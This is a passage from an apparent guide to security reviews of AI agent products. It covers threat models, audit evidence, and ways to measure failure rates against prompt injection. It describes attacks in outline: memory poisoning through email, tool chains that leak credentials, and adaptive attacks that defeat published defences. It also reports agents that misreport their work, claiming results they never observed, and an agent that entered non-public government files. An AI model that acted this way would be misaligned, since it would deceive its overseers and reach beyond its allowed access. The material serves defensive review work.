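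ATLAS also gives a rough guide to the evidence behind each technique. MITRE marks a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A reviewer short of time might test the realized ones first. But these labels are based on a technique's history, so they don't show whether it would work on the product under review. The mail assistant could be easy to attack with a technique that has worked only in research, and it might not be vulnerable to one that criminals use elsewhere.

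MITRE has also begun turning threats into reusable tests. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets the tester swap in different models (MITRE, 2026).

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes the smallest change to existing practice by adding a seventh category to STRIDE's six. The new "A" stands for AI agent-specific attacks and includes prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool use and reasoning subversion, in which an attacker steers the model's reasoning. The category is easy to remember, but it puts nearly everything new about agents under one letter, so the reviewer still has to work out the separate threats.

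### One threat, five labels

All these schemes include memory poisoning in some form. For example, a stranger's email could get the mail assistant to save a note to always copy invoices from a certain client to an outside address.

| Scheme | Where the planted note belongs | What the reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 17 threats | T1, memory poisoning, which includes short-term memory | Attack scenarios, and defences such as checking notes before saving them and keeping snapshots for rollback |
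| OWASP's Top 10 | ASI06, memory and context poisoning | A precedent in Google's Gemini |
| MAESTRO | Data operations, the layer for databases and other stores | A reminder to examine the store itself |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI agent context poisoning, "memory" variant | A common name and a maturity label |
| ASTRIDE | Context poisoning, under "A" | A reminder to consider it at all |

The labels differ slightly in scope. In MAESTRO, Huang defines data poisoning as tampering with training data, so the reviewer has to adapt the entry to cover notes the product saves while running. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* includes a variant in which the malicious text is simply earlier in the same conversation. If a maker says it has "addressed context poisoning", the reviewer should ask which data stores it means.

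In Sotiropoulos's account of the Gemini attack, the planted text still influences the assistant weeks later. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports another case, from Cisco's research on Claude Code, in which a routine developer workflow could lead to a persistent prompt injection.

The reviewer can't tell from any of the labels whether the mail assistant has the problem. They must still find every piece of code that writes to memory and work out whose text can reach it. They also need to know when the harness reads notes back, which tools the model has at that point, and whether the user can see and delete a bad note. A proper test needs at least two sessions, one to plant the note and another to see whether it changes anything.

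*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a reviewer needs. This survey of 66 studies sorts threats by the part affected, the boundary involved, the security property broken and the kinds of agent researchers have tested them on. For memory poisoning, the boundary lies between the agent and its environment or tools, and the broken property is the integrity of what the agent knows. These details fill most of a row in a threat table. However, Baek and colleagues say their scheme doesn't record the order of events, which an attack using a planted note mostly depends on.

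### What makes one threat model better than another?

Researchers can compare threat-modelling methods by giving analysts the same system and counting the valid threats they find per hour, the false alarms, and the threats they miss. Missed threats should matter most to a customer, but they are the hardest to count because someone first has to list every threat to the system.

Earlier research found that STRIDE analysis was slow and missed threats, but this doesn't show that an agent-specific list would do better. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods, which gave different results for the same system. We would need a list of the system's real threats to tell whether some methods missed real threats or others reported false ones.

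Automation could at least deal with the slowness. ASTRIDE offers a working prototype as well as a new category. In the prototype, several image-reading models each list threats from a diagram of the product, and another model merges their lists into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models using about 1,200 automatically generated records, each pairing a diagram with threats and defences, and set aside roughly 200 of them for testing. Training took 27 minutes.

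The paper calls the result accurate, but it doesn't report how many threats the system found or missed across the 200 test records, or how many of its findings were wrong. Its evidence consists of plots of the models' errors during training and sample answers from before and after training. The paper notes that the gap between training and validation errors suggests overfitting, meaning that a model has learned its examples too closely to do as well on new ones. In the sample answers, one model, Llama-Vision, found only prompt injection before training. After training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use in the same kind of diagram.

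The answer key is also a problem, because Bandara and colleagues generated the training data, including the threats. They mention "expert-annotated threat data" once, without saying who the experts were or what they annotated. A model that does well against such a key may only have learned the patterns of whatever program produced it. The researchers judge the merging step by comparing its output with the lists it merged, which can't reveal a threat missing from all of them. The agent threats in the sample answers are the same four given as examples in the merging model's instructions, so the samples provide little evidence of whether ASTRIDE can find anything unexpected.

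The ASTRIDE paper also compares the tool with seven earlier systems, but on features, such as whether a system can read images, and not on how many threats each one finds. A reviewer could reasonably use such a tool for suggestions, but if it found no threats, that would be little evidence that there are none.

### Which threats have researchers tested?

A threat list can include threats that nobody has carried out against a working agent. Baek and colleagues therefore separate the threats people have described, which they group into 32 families, from those that researchers have tried. To find out which threats had been tried, they examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released some of their code, attack text, data or test scripts.

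Most of this work concerns prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Less of it covers human oversight or attacks that carry over from one session to another. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested attacks on single agents and six tested attacks on groups of agents. The survey's main table cites seven works for indirect prompt injection but only one for manipulation of trust between people and agents, which is the category the false bank details belong to. A threat that has had little testing may still be dangerous, so a reviewer who finds one may have to design the test.

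The evidence is also immature in other ways. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. Baek and colleagues distinguish between changing the model's response, changing what the agent decides to do, and causing a verified harmful change in a real system. One benchmark counts an attack as successful if the attacker's goal is achieved in a simulated workplace, while another study counts changed answers on a multiple-choice test. For the mail assistant, an email that gets the model to write "I will forward the prices" is a much weaker result than one that gets the prices delivered to a stranger's server.

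Careful studies have reached different results on the safety of agents that pass messages along a chain. These agents were especially vulnerable when an attacker altered the messages, but in a study of private data leaking between agents, chains were among the safer arrangements. According to the survey, the results don't contradict each other, because the attackers had different powers and aims. But a reviewer can't draw a general rule about chains from either result.

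All these counts cover only the studies Baek and colleagues selected. Companies often keep their attack code private, and the survey would leave out that work however good it was.

### Do agents need categories of their own?

People who write threat lists for agents think ordinary methods leave too much out. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it doesn't properly cover poisoned training data, unpredictable agent behaviour or interactions between agents. Bandara and colleagues add that STRIDE relies on experts' manual work and so may leave agent threats undetected until late in development.

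A sceptic would reply that the reviewer only needs to draw the data flows, assume that anything the model reads may contain instructions, and apply the old categories. OWASP's list partly supports this view. OWASP describes agentic threats as either new or variations on existing ones, and relates ten of its 17 threats to entries in its older list for language-model applications. Privilege compromise, resource overload, repudiation and identity spoofing are also close to four of STRIDE's six categories.

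The mail assistant also partly supports the sceptics. The diagram already showed the arrow from the harness to the user, which carries the false bank details, and it showed the log as a data store. Checking that arrow for tampering and that store for disclosure would have found both threats, but the reviewer was concentrating on data leaving the company and missed them. The lists helped as reminders to look again at familiar parts of the diagram.

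Harm without an attacker is a harder case for the sceptics. OWASP's T7 covers agents that adopt harmful strategies without malicious input, and an analyst who starts by listing attackers may never think of it. The sceptic can answer that the reviewer should treat the model as untrusted anyway, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends. A limit in the harness that stops an agent from deleting a production database works whether the agent was attacked or made a mistake. This approach works well for actions but less well for false reports, because the harness can't easily detect untrue statements.

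The existing studies don't establish how much the new categories add. An attack experiment shows that a threat works against a particular agent, but not that a competent analyst with an ordinary diagram would have missed it. In the ASTRIDE samples, models name more agent threats after training on agent threats, as would be expected.

A better experiment would give two groups of similar analysts the same agent products. One group would use STRIDE with a page on prompt injection, and the other would use a threat list for agents. Experts who had no part in either method would score the results. The answer key couldn't come from OWASP's list, since that would favour the group using it. Flaws later found in the real products would make a fairer key, although that key would omit any flaws still undiscovered.

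Until someone runs that experiment, it's probably best to draw the system first and consult a list afterwards, since a reviewer who starts from the list may look only for what is on it. For the mail assistant, consulting the list takes perhaps an afternoon and adds three rows to the threat table: false payment details in an answer, a flood of approval requests, and private mail exposed through the log. The maker hasn't described a control for any of them, so the reviewer sends it written questions about all three.

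## What counts as evidence from the product itself?

The mail assistant's maker claims that it sends no mail without approval (C1), that incoming mail cannot write to memory (C3) and that it logs every tool call (C4). If the reviewer asked the maker's engineers, they would probably confirm these claims. Auditors of government computer systems and company accounts have written rules about how far to rely on such answers, and most of those rules also apply to agents.

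### What auditors accept

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53A, a set of procedures for checking whether security and privacy controls work. The *assessment method* entry in NIST's online glossary lists three methods: examine, interview and test. To examine is to inspect or study something, and the *examine* entry gives obtaining evidence as one purpose. An interview is a discussion that NIST says may "lead to the location of evidence". The *Test* entry describes running something under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

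Assessors mostly use interviews to decide where to look, although NIST does let interview results support a judgement about a control. US financial auditors have a stricter rule. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), doesn't let an auditor conclude that a control works just from asking the company's staff. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance.

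Suppose a company requires a manager to check every large payment against a contract. An auditor can ask the manager about it, watch the manager do it, look through the signed forms, or independently check some past payments against the contracts. Only the last would show that the manager has been signing without reading.

Auditors don't always follow the rule. The PCAOB (2013) reported that in 46 of the 309 audits covered by its general report on 2010 inspections, the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls.

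### From a statement to a repeated test

For software, it helps to split the auditors' four steps into six. Here they are for the claim that the assistant sends no mail without approval:

1. **A statement.** An engineer says that all outgoing mail needs approval. This proves that the engineer says so and probably believes it.
2. **A policy.** A company document requires approval for outgoing mail. This proves what the company wants. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, makes the same point about access: a policy of giving agents the least privilege they need doesn't prove that an agent had least privilege when an incident happened.
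3. **A configuration.** The approval setting is on in the installation that the reviewer looked at. The reviewer doesn't yet know what the setting does.
4. **Code.** The function that sends mail calls the approval check first. This proves what will happen if customers are running this code with that setting.
5. **A record of operation.** In last month's log, an approval comes before each sent message. This proves that the control worked on those occasions, if the log is complete.
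6. **A test repeated by the reviewer.** The reviewer gets the assistant to send a message and sees whether the approval screen appears, then does it again by other routes.

The order is only a rough guide. A log may cover a year of real use, while the reviewer's tests might cover two afternoons. Code can show that every outgoing message passes through one check, which no number of tests can show. A convincing "yes" therefore usually needs code, settings and a test.

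AS 2201 notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than that it is. More evidence of a weak kind doesn't help much with either conclusion. If five engineers give the same assurance, the reviewer's only evidence is still inquiry.

The reviewer should also record how closely they examined the product and how much of it they covered. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* treats these separately, as depth and coverage. For example, a reviewer who reads the approval function line by line, but only for one of the assistant's tools, has achieved high depth but low coverage. The overview also distinguishes examining a mechanism directly from reading someone else's description of it.

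### The artefacts

An agent product yields nine main kinds of artefact, though a reviewer rarely gets all of them.

| Artefact | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled system prompt | Which standing instructions and saved notes reach the model | Whether the model follows them |
| Tool definitions | Which tools the model can request, and with what arguments | What the tools' code does |
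| Permission settings | Which actions this installation blocks or sends for approval | Whether the harness applies the settings everywhere |
| Access-token scopes | The most the harness can do in a connected service | What it can do elsewhere |
| Harness code | Whether a check runs before every action of a given kind | Whether customers are running this code |
| Dependency list | Which outside packages the product includes, in which versions | Whether the product uses the faulty part of a package |
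| Network captures | Which machines the product contacted and, if the reviewer can decrypt the traffic, what it sent | Traffic between the maker's servers and other companies |
| Tool-call logs | What the agent did in past sessions | Whatever the harness didn't record |
| Sandbox behaviour | Whether programs that the agent runs can reach files or networks they shouldn't | Ways out that the reviewer didn't try |

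Some of this is already standard in audits of AI applications. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to ask for prompt templates, code commits, dependency lists and deployment scripts, and to check for logs tagged with the deployed version. The guidelines mostly have the auditor ask for samples, but the reviewer should choose them, because the maker will naturally offer its tidiest ones. If the reviewer picks items because they look suspicious, AS 1105 warns that the results can't be projected onto the rest.

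Reviewers need to capture the system prompt at the moment the harness sends it to the model, because the template in the maker's files lacks whatever the harness adds later, including memory notes that an attacker might have planted. If the captured prompt contains "never save notes from emails", this shows that the maker asks the model not to save them, but the instruction doesn't prevent the model from requesting the memory tool.

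Tool definitions are easy to collect, but reviewers can easily overrate them as evidence. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, give the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast as described but also sends the contents of a credentials file with its web request. The model receives only the tool's description, not its code, so it cannot detect this. Santra and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the descriptions of MCP tools did not match their code in 10% to 13% of cases. Some tools have no description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) partly attributes this to a software kit that can generate descriptions from developers' comments, which leaves the description blank when there is no comment.

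Even an accurate tool definition describes only how to call the tool. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that a reliable agent and one that overstates its abilities would publish the same advertisement. Tools in the code can also be missing, duplicated or unusable in the running product. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 19 issues with tool registration and discovery, which can cause these faults. The reviewer needs a list of the tools in the code, a list of those in the running product, and an explanation for each difference.

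A review also has to consider how the tools work together. Santra and colleagues describe three tools that look harmless individually. One saves an access key in shared memory, another writes that memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to an outside debugging service. Together they give the key to a company that never needed it. The researchers built a program to find such chains in source code and ran it on 43 real agents. It found 123 paths to running code or exposing credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists. They also wrote working attacks for ten of the more serious findings. The remaining paths may be exploitable too, but a path in the code is weaker evidence than a working attack.

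Permission settings often come as presets with reassuring names. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) has a "workspace-write" mode that allows controlled file edits, asks the user about broad network actions and denies destructive commands. Rules and per-tool labels then adjust the preset for each call. A reviewer who records only the mode's name therefore misses the rules and labels that determine whether a particular call goes through.

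Access-token scopes are probably the most useful evidence on the list for the effort of checking them. A scope is a permission attached to a token, such as "read mail" or "create calendar events", and the mail service enforces it whatever the harness does. The scopes therefore limit the blast radius, meaning everything an attacker could reach or change after taking control of the agent. The mail assistant has no delete tool, but if its token permits deletion, someone who steals the token can empty the inbox. The reviewer can usually read the scopes from the customer's account with the mail service, without relying on the maker.

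Sandbox behaviour matters mostly for coding agents. The reviewer has the agent run a small program that tries to open a file outside its permitted folder and contact an outside address, then checks whether either attempt worked. The mail assistant doesn't run programs for its user, so the reviewer marks this test "not applicable" rather than as a pass.

### Tying evidence to a version

An artefact is useful only if the reviewer can show which product it came from. Reviewers do this mainly by recording the commit, the hash, the date and who collected the artefact.

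A commit identifies one saved state of the maker's code. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file gives a different string. To link the code to the product on sale, the reviewer builds the program from the code at the stated commit and compares its hash with the hash of the installed program. If the hashes match, the reviewer has read the right code. A mismatch may be harmless, since some build tools write the time into the file, but the maker has to explain it before the reviewer relies on the code.

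A typical entry in the reviewer's evidence list might read "E12, approval settings, exported from the live administrator console by the reviewer, 14 October 2026, 10:20, build 4.2", followed by the commit and the file's hash. The hash lets anyone confirm later that the export hasn't changed. It can't show that the export was accurate in the first place, so the entry also names the person who collected it. AS 1105 treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and it requires auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces or the company's controls over it.

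Evidence from an outsider raises a similar problem when it reaches the reviewer through the maker. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB requires financial auditors to find out how a company received and processed electronic information from outside sources, and to test either the information or the company's controls over it. Suppose the mail assistant's maker forwards a spreadsheet of messages and says they came from the mail service. The reviewer could investigate how the maker prepared the spreadsheet, but it's easier to download the same records from the mail service with the customer's permission.

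The reviewer can't calculate the hash of a model that runs on another company's servers, so they record the model name that the provider returns and the date of every test. The maker may also release an update during the review. Under AS 2201, financial auditors handle the equivalent problem by considering what has changed since their test and how much more evidence they need for the remaining period. The security reviewer compares the two commits and repeats any tests that the changes could have affected, which won't take long if the update changed only the colours on the approval screen.

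### Three claims, followed to a verdict

The findings below are invented, like the product, but each involves a kind of discrepancy that a reviewer could easily meet.

**C4: the assistant logs every tool call with its arguments and the user's identity.** The reviewer tests this claim first by giving the assistant twenty small jobs, each of which leaves a trace somewhere the maker doesn't control: a test mailbox, a calendar, or a web server that the reviewer runs and has added to the allowed domains. They then compare the traces with the log to find any actions the log missed and any entries for actions that didn't happen.

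All twenty calls are in the log under the right user. But one web address is 1,400 characters long on the reviewer's server and only 500 in the log, because the harness code limits the length of any logged argument. C4 is therefore false as worded. The reviewer can still use the log to see which tools ran and when, but not everything that a web request carried.

**C1: the assistant sends no mail without the user's approval.** In the code, the harness holds back any action on an approval list until the user agrees. The list in the code includes only sending mail and creating an event with outside guests, so someone who read only the code would pass this claim.

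When the live service starts, however, it loads a list from a settings file, which replaces the list in the code. The reviewer exports the live settings and finds only one entry, for sending mail. They ask the assistant to create an event with a guest at their test address. No approval screen appears, and the invitation arrives a few seconds later. C1 is false for this version with these settings.

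The code was sound, but the deployed list was wrong, much as with the `ping` entry in Claude Code's list of commands. Reviewers can automate the comparison of the intended list with the deployed one. NIST (2016) describes automated checks that compare a system's desired and actual states, and the maker could run one on the approval list at every release.

**C3: incoming mail cannot write to memory.** The system prompt includes an instruction not to save notes from emails, which the reviewer records but doesn't count as evidence. The harness code is stronger evidence because only one function writes to the memory store, and it blocks writes once the session has used the mail tool. The reviewer confirms that the live settings don't switch this off, sends the assistant an email asking it to save a note, and compares the memory store before and afterwards. The store is unchanged, and the log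 contains a refused request from the model.

That refused request is better evidence than an empty memory store alone. It shows that the model tried to save the note and the harness stopped it, so the result didn't depend on the model's judgement. If the model had ignored the message, the harness's check would not have been tested.

The one gap is calendar invitations. The assistant can read them through the calendar tool instead of the mail tool, and their descriptions may contain text from a stranger. The reviewer therefore reports that C3 holds for messages that the assistant reads through the mail tool, and lists invitations as an open route into memory.

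### Asking the assistant about itself

Asking the assistant about its permissions might be quicker, but the model can answer only from the text it has received. If the user types "Can you send anything without my approval?", it will probably say no. If the maker's standing instructions mention approval for outgoing messages, the model will repeat that. It doesn't have access to the settings file with the missing entry, the token's scopes or the code behind the tools.

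Studies also give reasons to doubt what agents report about themselves. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) didn't reliably keep track of who could see which channel. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), researchers removed the tool for reading an application on a student financial-aid portal. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools, then presented their conclusions as though they had come from the required source. The researchers picked their cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a closely related fault, in which a tool call fails and the model reports a result it never observed. For example, it might say that the tests pass when the program that runs them has crashed.

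The reviewer should treat the assistant's answers as a weak form of inquiry. They can be useful leads. For example, if the assistant mentions a tool that isn't on the maker's list, the reviewer should look for it. But the assistant saying "I don't have permission to do that" isn't evidence of a permission setting.

### When the log can't be trusted

The test of C4 showed that a log can be unintentionally incomplete. Logs can also miss actions when the logging service fails and the agent keeps working. The reviewer can check for this by switching off the logging service in a test installation and giving the agent a job. If the job succeeds and leaves no record, an attacker who can disrupt logging can act undetected by the log.

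Someone might also change the log afterwards, so the reviewer asks which accounts can edit or delete entries, then tries to do so with an ordinary administrator account. Agents that run on the user's own computer need particular care because they may be able to edit the evidence. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw agents can run arbitrary commands and modify their own configuration. Such an agent may change its settings during a test, so the reviewer should export them both before and after.

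The usual remedy is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system that neither the agent nor the product's administrators can alter. The maker can also include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so this works only if the maker regularly saves the latest hash somewhere else.

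Even an accurate log of tool calls omits much of what an investigator would want. Goli argues that the evidence should include the permissions, allowed tools and token scope in force when the action occurred. If the mail assistant's maker corrects its approval list tomorrow without keeping that record, an investigator next year will find an unapproved invitation in the log and current settings that forbid it. The investigator won't be able to tell whether the check failed or didn't yet exist. Goli also wants a record of what the agent read before it acted. That would make it much easier to trace an injected instruction to its source, but it would also put even more private mail into the log.

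### What interviews and policies are good for

A review should include interviews because some of the most useful facts about a product aren't visible in it. AS 2201 recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one transaction through the company's systems and questions staff at each important step. Auditors often find missing controls this way, which is hard to do from documents that describe only the controls that exist.

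For the mail assistant, the reviewer asks an engineer to follow one email from arrival to reply. When they reach the approval list, the engineer recalls that a colleague removed invitations during a customer trial, after complaints about too many approval screens, and never put them back. The company's policy still requires approval for invitations, so the reviewer knows the missing entry is a mistake rather than a design decision. The maker can fix it without debating what the product should do.

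The engineer also mentions a support console that lets staff open any customer's memory notes to investigate faults. The console isn't on the reviewer's diagram or the maker's, and testing the assistant would not have revealed it. The reviewer adds it to the diagram, then asks for a list of the staff accounts that can open it and a record of its use over the past month.

Incident handling is even harder to see from the product. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal. Goli reports that the agency concerned, Services Australia, wasn't notified until 10 September, almost three months later. A reviewer couldn't have predicted that delay from the agent's code and settings alone. They would have had to ask who decides when to notify an outsider and look at how the company had handled earlier incidents.

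A small maker could object that demanding evidence favours companies with large compliance departments. AS 2201 partly addresses this by allowing inquiry combined with observation, less formal documents or re-performance when a small company has few formal records. Product evidence also often takes less work to produce than paperwork. Exporting the approval settings takes a few minutes, and a reviewer would learn more from the export than from a twenty-page access policy.

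The reviewer can use interviews and policies to find out what to check, but should mark any answer that rests on them alone. If the maker says that two engineers can open the support console but never produces the list of accounts, the reviewer publishes the answer with a note that only the maker's word supports it. The answer counts towards the written-answer rate, which is the share of applicable questions that the maker has answered specifically and in writing. It does not count towards the evidenced-answer rate, which also requires the reviewer to have confirmed the answer with product evidence. Some answers may always carry the note, such as those about how managers would behave in a crisis, because no product setting can show this.

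### When the reviewer can't see the code

Many makers run the harness on their own servers and won't release its code. The reviewer then needs other routes to the same facts.

One option is for the reviewer to watch over a screen share while an engineer opens the live settings. The reviewer decides what to open and saves a copy with the time and the server's name. AS 1105 cautions that observation covers only that moment and that people may behave differently while someone is watching. But it would have been enough to find the missing entry in the approval list.

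Other companies' records are often better evidence because the maker doesn't control them. The mail service records what the assistant's token did, and the operator of the tool server may have recorded the queries it received. If the assistant sent a message that its own log doesn't mention, a reviewer could find it in the mail service's record without the maker's help.

The reviewer can also negotiate for partial access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the second, auditors get partial inside access to key systems and can remove and examine all the protections. This access would be very useful for C3. If the memory stays empty after a hostile message, an outsider can't tell whether the harness blocked the note or the model didn't act on the message. The reviewer could find out by switching off the harness check in a test copy and sending the message again.

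Reviewers can't inspect every part of a product. When Santra and colleagues' program can't analyze a piece of code, it labels that code "UNKNOWN" instead of safe. Reviewers need the same option alongside "safe" and "unsafe". If the maker of the mail assistant kept its harness code private and refused a test copy, C3 would be unknown, even if the maker's engineers described the check sincerely. The reviewer could report only how many hostile messages they had sent and that none had left a note in memory.

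## How can a control be tested when the model's behaviour varies?

If a reviewer sends the mail assistant the same hostile email twice, the model may ignore it the first time and obey it the second. Passing a single test is therefore weak evidence that a control works if it relies on the model, but much stronger evidence if ordinary code enforces it, so the reviewer starts by sorting the controls into these two kinds.

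### Controls in code and controls in the model

The mail assistant's domain check is ordinary code, so it returns the same answer every time for the same address and settings. The reviewer can read the function and then run boundary tests, which try inputs just inside and just outside the limit. For claim C2, that the assistant fetches pages only from allowed domains, the tests would include an allowed address, a similar address that isn't on the list, and an allowed page that redirects elsewhere. One try at each boundary is usually enough.

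The reviewer can run these tests without the model by submitting the forbidden tool call by hand to a test copy of the harness and checking whether the harness blocks it. This is much quicker than tricking the model into making the call.

Suppose the reviewer asks in writing about false bank details, and the maker answers that the assistant warns the user whenever an email changes a supplier's account number. The warning depends on an instruction in the system prompt, which the model usually follows, and no function enforces it. The reviewer can measure how often the model fails to give the warning, but can't rule out failure by reading the prompt or the code.

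Some controls are harder to classify. A filter that flags suspicious emails is a separate program, but whether it catches a new wording depends on its training, so the reviewer should measure its failure rate too. Code can guarantee that the approval screen appears, but not that the user reads it.

### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

The AI Red Team at the chip maker NVIDIA, whose job is to attack AI systems before others do, spent six months testing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that are always on. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, lists four failures that kept recurring, whatever harness the agents used:

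- **No access control.** Several agents held individual users' credentials but would take requests from anyone authorised to use the internal network.
- **Tools that can run any code.** The team calls this the single highest-impact risk in an agent that an attacker can reach.
- **No limits on outgoing network connections.** An attacker could send data out or connect directly to the machine the agent ran on.
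- **Secrets in plain text.** The agents could read access keys and tokens stored in their own working environment.

All four are faults in the ordinary software around the model, so a reviewer can look for them without measuring failure rates. For the mail assistant, one check is to search the captured system prompt for the mail token.

The protection the team met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging the first one's inputs or outputs. NVIDIA argues that both are as unreliable as any other language model, and that the first line of defence should be fixed limits that the agent can't change. The team's own difficulties support this. Where an agent had tight network limits, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. Even then, they could often get credentials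 out through the chat window, because the model still had access to them.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, so readers can't tell from its list how common these failures are. The list is still a good set of things to check first.

### How many attempts are enough?

To test the warning about bank details, the reviewer writes 60 different emails containing false account numbers and sends each one once. The assistant warns the user every time. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the reviewer wants to know how high it could be.

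If the assistant failed on a share *p* of such emails, the chance of 60 clean results in a row would be (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a *p* of about 4.9%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, 60 clean results in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

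A reviewer needs 299 attempts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If one attempt fails, they need 473 in total. They should choose the number of attempts before starting, because a tester who stops whenever the results look good will report failure rates that are too low.

A 1% failure rate may not be acceptable, because an attacker can try more than once. If each email has a 1% chance of success, 100 emails have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). The same email sent to 500 employees would almost certainly work on at least one of them. The reviewer's test of 60 emails would miss a 1% failure rate more often than not.

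These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and it's easy to break that assumption by accident. Suppose a reviewer writes only 20 emails and sends each one 15 times. If each email either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is about 14%, the same as for 20 attempts. With 300 independent attempts, it would be below 1%. A reviewer needs repeats to measure how reliably each email works, and new emails to find out how many kinds of email work.

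Published results also differ from what the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got past that model 4.7% of the time, and that the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, so attackers soon succeeded in the easy ones and kept failing in the rest. The reviewer should report results for each route into the product separately, because a customer whose product resembles the easy scenarios faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

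The same arithmetic applies when a vendor reports no successful attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported none against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. That is a very good result, but it applies only to scenarios and attackers like the ones Anthropic used.

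### Why the bound fails against an adaptive attacker

The bound applies only to emails drawn from the same distribution as the reviewer's 60, and a real attacker's emails may be different. An adaptive attacker can work out why one email failed and write the next to avoid the problem. Since the attacker needs only one email to work, the average success rate matters little to them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using methods tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with the tuned ones. Against a model trained to resist injections,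 it rose from 2% to 96%.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time. But more than 500 people took part in that competition, and an ordinary review can't hire that many testers.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, inside information about the defence. They argue that this is normal practice in security, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. A maker might reasonably answer that few strangers would put that much effort into attacking one company's inbox.

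In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with far fewer resources, who learns only whether each attempt worked and has a small number of tries. A language model uses the results so far to write the next attempt. One filter, PIGuard, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker got through 28% of the time. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, which used a different setup and gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, attacks got past PIGuard 71% of the time. A failure rate therefore means little unless the reviewer also reports what the attacker knew and how long they tried.

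Limits on the agent's actions held up better. Five of the ten defences in AutoDojo had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero. The adaptive attacker succeeded more often against four of them. The exception, Progent, restricts which tool calls the agent may make. This fits NVIDIA's argument, but such limits can also hinder the agent's work. Ma and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

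They also found that attacks worked much more often when the user's request let what the agent read determine its actions. The mail assistant's Monday request to "answer anything urgent from clients" is close to this kind of request. A reviewer who tests only precise requests, such as "summarise the email from Anna", will probably get results that make the product look safer than it is.

A review of ordinary size can still include an adaptive test. The reviewer gives a skilled tester the system prompt, a description of the defences and a fixed number of days, and lets them see the result of each attempt. An automated attacker can work alongside the tester. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that such testing should look for attacks that differ in substance, since many copies of one attack cover very little. If nobody succeeds, the report should describe the testing effort instead of giving a percentage,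 for example "one tester with full documentation failed to get a false account number past the warning in three days". Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust.

### What the large tests have found

Gray Swan's public competitions provide much of the data on attacks against agents. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and that every model broke its rules for every kind of behaviour targeted. Indirect injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks, and most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. These attacks had all worked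 before, so the results show what a well-prepared attacker could do rather than what happens on average.

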